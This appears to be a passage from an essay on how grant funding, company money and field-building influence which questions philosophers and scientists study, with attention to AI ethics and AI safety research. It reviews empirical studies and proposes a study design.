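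Scientists' decisions to apply for a grant depended far more on its similarity to their past work than on money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the closest 1% of scientists to a call's subject had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A call that looks like an attempt to steer a field therefore mostly attracts scientists who already do similar work. ACSH adds that many of the scientists who did change subjects returned to their earlier interests when the grant ended.

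Changing the size or length of a grant seems to have little effect on researchers' plans either. For *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed professors at 150 large American research universities. They offered each professor an imaginary grant of random size and length and asked how it would change their work, for example whether they would take more risks or move further from their current projects. Making a grant 15% to 30% larger or longer changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that the design of grants matters more for who applies than for what recipients do.

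The professors answered questions about hypothetical money that they could spend on any project they liked. The survey therefore provides little evidence about grants that pay for only one subject, the kind critics of funders usually have in mind.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), a study of real grants, found larger effects. It compared 73 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of a prestigious NIH grant. The institute funds people rather than projects, for five years at a time, and reviewers are lenient at the first renewal. NIH grants usually pay for a defined project and are harder to renew after a failure.

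Compared with similar prize winners, the Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers and 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse in citations than anything they had published before their appointment. The keywords of their papers were more novel and changed more after the appointment, which suggests that freedom led them to new subjects.

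The institute didn't choose its scientists at random, though, and it also gave them more money, prestige and contact with one another. The researchers tried to allow for these advantages, but it is hard to say how much of the difference came from freedom alone. Project grants can also allow more freedom than they appear to. When the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to the NIH in 1980, reviewers advised him to drop one of his three projects. He spent almost all his effort on that project anyway, and it later won him a share of a Nobel Prize.

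Reviewers penalise researchers who change direction. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, analysed 103,164 NIH grant periods between 1980 and 2015. The tenth of grants that had moved furthest from the investigator's earlier work had a renewal rate 6.9 percentage points (about 15%) lower than the tenth that had moved least. Some of these projects may have deserved to end, but Azoulay and Greenblatt controlled for many features of the investigators, grants and institutions.

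Azoulay and Greenblatt also cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, which funded research during the Covid-19 pandemic and is separate from the Cosmos Institute's grants of the same name. Of those scientists, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies did not constrain them. The changes included bolder projects as well as new topics. People who apply to an unusual scheme may also be more frustrated than most scientists.

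If reviewers reward researchers for continuing what they already do, funders can strongly influence which topics get studied, even though scientists have been found to be reluctant to change topics. A philosopher with ten papers on algorithmic fairness will probably find it easier to win a grant for an eleventh than for her first paper on the moral status of machines. The premise that researchers adapt to funders is then partly true, but they adapt by keeping the same topics, and a study that looks only for changes of subject could easily miss this.

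### Are philosophers easier to move?

A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, new animals and technicians with different skills, while a philosopher may need only six months of reading. Getting a philosopher to change topic therefore surely costs much less than the estimate of $1 million a year. A modest grant can also make a bigger difference to a philosopher. If it frees her from half her teaching, it might double her research time, while the same sum would add little to the budget of a large laboratory.

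A philosopher with a permanent post can ignore a funder's call for proposals and write the paper she had planned, because she needs only her salary and a library. Most biologists can't continue their research without a grant. Funders therefore need less money to change what philosophers work on, but philosophers can also refuse it more easily. The biomedical studies can't show which effect is stronger.

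Expertise and reputation are hard to replace in any field. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their papers have. The study covers more than 25 million papers over 45 years, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus*, and the penalty also applied to researchers who switched to Covid-19 during the pandemic. The penalty may be smaller for philosophers who take up AI, since much of what they know remains useful. Seth Lazar, for example, kept asking questions about risk and authority when he moved from the ethics of war to AI.

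Funders probably have the most influence over which questions junior philosophers study. A professor can wait for a funder who likes her project, but a postdoctoral researcher whose contract is ending has to apply for the jobs that exist. In Myers and Tham's survey, longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, which suggests that people without secure jobs can't make much use of the freedom a grant offers. Studies of professors may therefore underestimate how much funding affects what a discipline studies.

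### Students, posts and workshops

A funder can change a field over time even if no researcher changes topic. The philosophers of science Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner show how in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). Their example is a group of heart drugs that doctors prescribed widely in the 1980s to suppress irregular heartbeats. Many researchers believed suppressing them would prevent heart attacks, but a large trial later showed the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs killed at least tens of thousands of people.

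Before the trial, cardiologists disagreed about how to test such drugs. Some wanted to count deaths, which took years. Others checked whether the drug made the heartbeat regular, which took days and made the drugs look good. Companies funded the second group. Those researchers published more, wrote textbooks and sat on government panels, and their method became standard. They had held the same views before any company paid them. One of them, Roger Winkle, began more rigorous tests after he noticed deadly side effects, and the companies cancelled his contracts.

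Holman and Bruner then built a computer model in which nobody is biased by money at all. Twenty researchers repeatedly choose between two treatments, one of which works 50% of the time and the other 45%. They use somewhat different methods, so some of them get results that favour the worse treatment. A company pays for extra experiments by those researchers. Researchers leave from time to time, and each newcomer learns the methods of an existing member *k* with a probability that depends on how many experiments *k* runs:

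> **Chance that a newcomer learns *k*'s methods** = *k*'s output ÷ everybody's output

If ten researchers are equally productive, each has a 10% chance of training the next newcomer. If a company triples one researcher's output, her chance rises to 3 in 12, or 25%, and each of the others' falls to about 8%. After several rounds her methods can dominate the field. In the simulations, even small amounts of company money made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment. The money had no such effect if everyone used the same methods from the start, because the company had no differences in method to choose between.

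The model only partly fits philosophy. Philosophers seldom run trials that could show which of two theories works better, and they rarely reach a consensus. But the part about newcomers doesn't depend on trials. A philosopher with a grant for three doctoral students will train more successors than an equally good colleague without one. Her students will tend to take up her questions, without anyone having abandoned a topic for money. So the argument's conclusion can be true even if its second premise is false.

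Some evidence from the sciences suggests this effect is large. According to MIT News, the Howard Hughes scientists mentored an average of 1.13 winners of early-career prizes, compared with 0.24 for the NIH group. Talented students may have sought out famous laboratories, so the money didn't necessarily make the students better, but it did influence who taught them.

Supervisors matter even more to students who want to change disciplines, as many philosophers of AI do. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that universities are less likely to admit doctoral applicants who make such a change. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage. If a funder pays for a centre where philosophers work beside computer scientists, students there can get such a recommendation. Equally able students in a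 traditional department may not know anyone who could write one.

Funding also affects who stays in a field. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* describes a study of laboratories that depended on a single NIH grant and renewed it. When the new money came more than 30 days late, staff were three percentage points more likely to leave employment in the United States, an increase of almost 40%. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were affected most. A small group of philosophers with one donor is in a similar position, as were the researchers who had counted on FTX's money.

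Safety funders have gone further than most in building a community. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions support one another. In their example, a student joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the debates online and takes a job at an AI company, where she reads safety research from the same forums. At each step she meets people who consider the same questions urgent.

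The study documents these connections well, but it doesn't show what the student would have done otherwise. She joined the group because she was already worried about AI, so the connections could also reflect selection. A community like this can still narrow the questions its members ask, because they rarely meet anyone who thinks they are the wrong questions, though universities have their own fashions too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that safety researchers left academia's baggage behind by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

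### Would philosophers have studied the neglected questions anyway?

The third premise, about what would have happened without the money, can fail in two ways. Philosophers may study a question even though nobody funds it, as they have done with most questions in the history of the subject. Or they may neglect it whether or not anyone funds it, because it bores them or because they don't know how to make progress on it.

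A philosopher who takes a fellowship to work on AI and catastrophe might otherwise have studied AI and discrimination, as critics tend to assume, but she might also have written about the nature of time or left philosophy to become a lawyer. If she would have become a lawyer, the fellowship added a philosopher to the field without drawing her away from other philosophical research.

Roytburg and Miller's comparison of safety and ethics papers gives a little evidence on this. Of the papers they collected from 2020 to 2025, 2,874 used only the vocabulary of safety, 2,959 used only that of ethics, and 609 used both. Safety funding grew enormously in those years, yet ethics papers slightly outnumbered safety papers over the whole period. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety funding has drawn most researchers away from ethics. But there might have been even more ethics papers without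 that funding, and the totals depend on the choice of conferences, two of which specialise in the ethics and social effects of AI.

Roytburg and Miller attribute the gap between AI safety and AI ethics partly to separate funding streams. That is plausible, but their data cover who wrote papers together, not who paid for them. They also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. The figure was still 53% when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, so most of this concentration is a feature of the whole network. The evidence for the separation itself is stronger. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics author are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

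The third premise is most plausible for research that philosophers can't do alone. If no funder wants an expensive study of whether people lose moral skill when they rely on AI, it probably won't happen, but a philosopher can still write an essay alone on whether such a loss would matter. The source of money should therefore affect the evidence available to philosophers more than the arguments they make.

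### Company money for AI ethics

OpenAI, Google and other companies pay academics to study the morality of the companies' own products. The suspicion that funders steer research is strongest in these cases, because the funder can lose money if the findings are unfavorable.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to find out how common such payments are. They used the published CVs of computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley to record who had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on it between January 2015 and April 2020.

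| | Professors | Funding known | Had company money | Share of those known | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 149 | 77 | 52% | 29% |
| AI | 135 | 83 | 48 | 58% | 36% |
| AI ethics | 49 | 33 | 19 | 58% | 39% |

If jobs, internships and support during graduate study are included, 32 of the 33 had some tie to a company, though a single summer internship is enough to count. Those who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have received company grants than AI professors in general, so the figures aren't evidence that companies were targeting ethics. All of these professors were computer scientists at rich universities, whereas philosophers need less money and probably receive less from companies, as Lazar's record suggests.

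The figures show that conflicts of interest are common, but not that they change anyone's conclusions. To argue that they do, Abdalla and Abdalla rely on a comparison with the tobacco industry. By 1986, the industry's research council had spent more than $130 million and paid for nearly 2,600 papers. Most of that money went to subjects other than the effects of smoking on health. The council refused proposals that accepted that nicotine was addictive, and it supported basic research on cancer because this was less threatening. Much of that research was good, and the companies later showed juries a list of the universities they had supported.

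An AI company could have a similar effect without any plan to deceive. Suppose it sells software that ranks job applicants. It might pay a professor to make the software's errors equally common among men and women, but it would have less reason to pay her to ask whether employers should rank people by machine at all. If many professors need grants, more of them will work on the first problem than the second, even if every paper is honest. Abdalla and Abdalla think this has already happened, and that much research on fairness treats a social problem as a mathematical one. Computer scientists might have done that without company funding, because they are good at mathematics.

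Little is public about the conditions companies attach to their grants. Google's small gift to Lazar's lab was unrestricted, while OpenAI's grant paid for a specific project. Leaked documents show that Google told its own researchers to "strike a positive tone" in papers on some subjects. Abdalla and Abdalla suspect that public relations staff may also vet grants to outsiders, but offer no direct evidence. Google has denied working with universities to influence policy, but a former member of its policy staff disputed this and described using a professor's work for that purpose.

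Abdalla and Abdalla also cite a report that Eric Schmidt, after leaving Google, received advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. The report illustrates how funders can select researchers through personal contacts, without putting any condition in a contract. All foundations take advice, however, and AI2050's closed nominations are a formal way of doing so.

Peer review is a weak safeguard against biased work, though defenders of company money often say it will catch such work. As Abdalla and Abdalla point out, it didn't stop tobacco companies from biasing medical research. Reviewers judge only the papers they receive, so they can't notice which questions nobody studied. A better defence is that companies control the systems that critics want to study, so a researcher who refuses all contact may have nothing to examine. Abdalla and Abdalla accept this and want laws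 that force companies to give independent academics access to their systems. They also concede that technology companies, unlike tobacco companies, have probably done more good than harm.

There are similar worries about FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), the main conference on AI ethics. Google sponsored it in each of its first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook each did so in two. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) worry most about what research leaves out because of ties to industry. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) argues that technology companies and ethicists need each other, because the companies' failures give ethicists something to study and taking part in the discussion makes the companies look more legitimate.

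Participants in a survey reported in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) disagreed about industry's role in the conference. One complained that some questions "are difficult to ask within industrial research", and another asked for stricter disclosure of funding. Others hoped the conference would find a way for industry to contribute, because many good researchers work there. These are informed opinions, but they include no comparison of what sponsored and unsponsored researchers publish. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that hardly anyone has studied how sponsorship affects conferences beyond single cases, most of them in medicine and public health.

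### What could funders do about it?

Unrestricted grants are the most obvious remedy for steering. The Howard Hughes results suggest that people with more freedom explore new subjects, and a philosopher with such a grant doesn't have to defend every change of mind. But the donor still chooses who gets the money. A safety funder could remove most of the steering by giving ten philosophers complete freedom, and still have chosen all ten because it likes what they already write.

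Having several funders with different interests deals with selection better and protects researchers when one donor leaves. But in Holman and Bruner's model, public money can amplify a company's choice. Suppose a research council gives its grants to whoever has published the most. A philosopher whose company grant paid for two assistants will have more papers than a rival who worked alone, so the council will choose her too. The council could avoid this by ignoring papers that other funders paid for, or by judging a few of each applicant's best papers instead of counting them all.

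Disclosure takes very little effort. By 2023 ACM FAccT had a sponsorship policy and a page disclosing its funding sources. If every paper named its funders, readers could discount the claims they found suspicious, and researchers could compare what different funders pay for. Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure only makes people aware that a problem exists. They prefer "sequestration", which means ending or severely limiting financial ties between academics and industry.

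That would be a serious loss for philosophers who test AI systems, unless governments gave them access and replaced the money. It would also do nothing about foundations, whose preferences can be just as strong. Disclosure seems the better first step, though it can't reveal the projects that funders turned down. A foundation could help by publishing the topics of rejected applications without the applicants' names.

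Open calls make it easier for unknown philosophers to apply than closed nominations do, but an open call may still fund only one subject. Myers's results suggest that most applicants to such a call will already work on something close to that subject. A call that accepts any question in philosophy gives the funder much less influence over topics and gives more to the reviewers, who have their own preferred subjects.

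A partial lottery also limits reviewers' influence. Reviewers reject the weak proposals, and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. An unfashionable but competent project on consent to catastrophic risk then has the same chance as a fashionable one on agents. But if reviewers can tell good proposals from very good ones, the lottery discards some useful information. It also can't help with topics that nobody proposes because everyone expects reviewers to dislike them. Donors who want to prevent a particular disaster have little reason to use a lottery across all of philosophy, but they could use one among the proposals that meet their aims.

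### A study that would settle more of the question

Researchers could test whether funding changes what philosophers study by comparing those who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. If a council funds the best 23 of 100 proposals, the applicants ranked 22nd and 25th are probably about equally good, and luck explains much of why one was funded and the other wasn't. Researchers could collect everything the two groups published in the five years before and after the decision, and have readers who don't know who won sort the papers by topic.

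Suppose six in ten of the grant winners' later papers are on the subject they proposed. If the share is five in ten for applicants who narrowly missed a grant, the money made little difference to what the winners studied. If it is one in ten, the grant largely determined whether they pursued the subject. The winners' papers from before the decision would show whether they were already working on it.

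If 30% of the near-misses later worked on the funder's subject and a grant raised this to 45%, the study would need about 160 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. AI2050 has supported far too few philosophers, so several funders would have to pool their records. The Australian Research Council may have received enough applications from philosophy as a whole, but probably not enough on AI.

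Funders would also have to share information they usually keep private. Azoulay and Greenblatt could study only successful applications to the NIH, and the agency destroys individual reviewers' scores to protect their anonymity. AI2050 would have to reveal whom its nominators suggested. A funder that used a lottery would make the comparison much cleaner, because chance alone would determine which applicants in the lottery received money.

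Even a perfect comparison of this kind would miss some of the funders' influence, because a philosopher who changes her project to suit a call for proposals may keep the new topic whether she wins or loses. To detect this, researchers would also need to follow philosophers who never applied, and check whether work on a subject rises after a large call compared with similar subjects that had no call. Longview's calls on digital minds would be a good test, because they have clear dates and earlier work on the subject is easy to find.

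The influence on students would take longest to measure. Researchers could compare the dissertations written over the next ten years in departments that won money for a centre with those written in departments that nearly did. If the funded departments produced many more dissertations on the funder's questions, the researchers would have to find out whether the students were already interested in those questions when they arrived.
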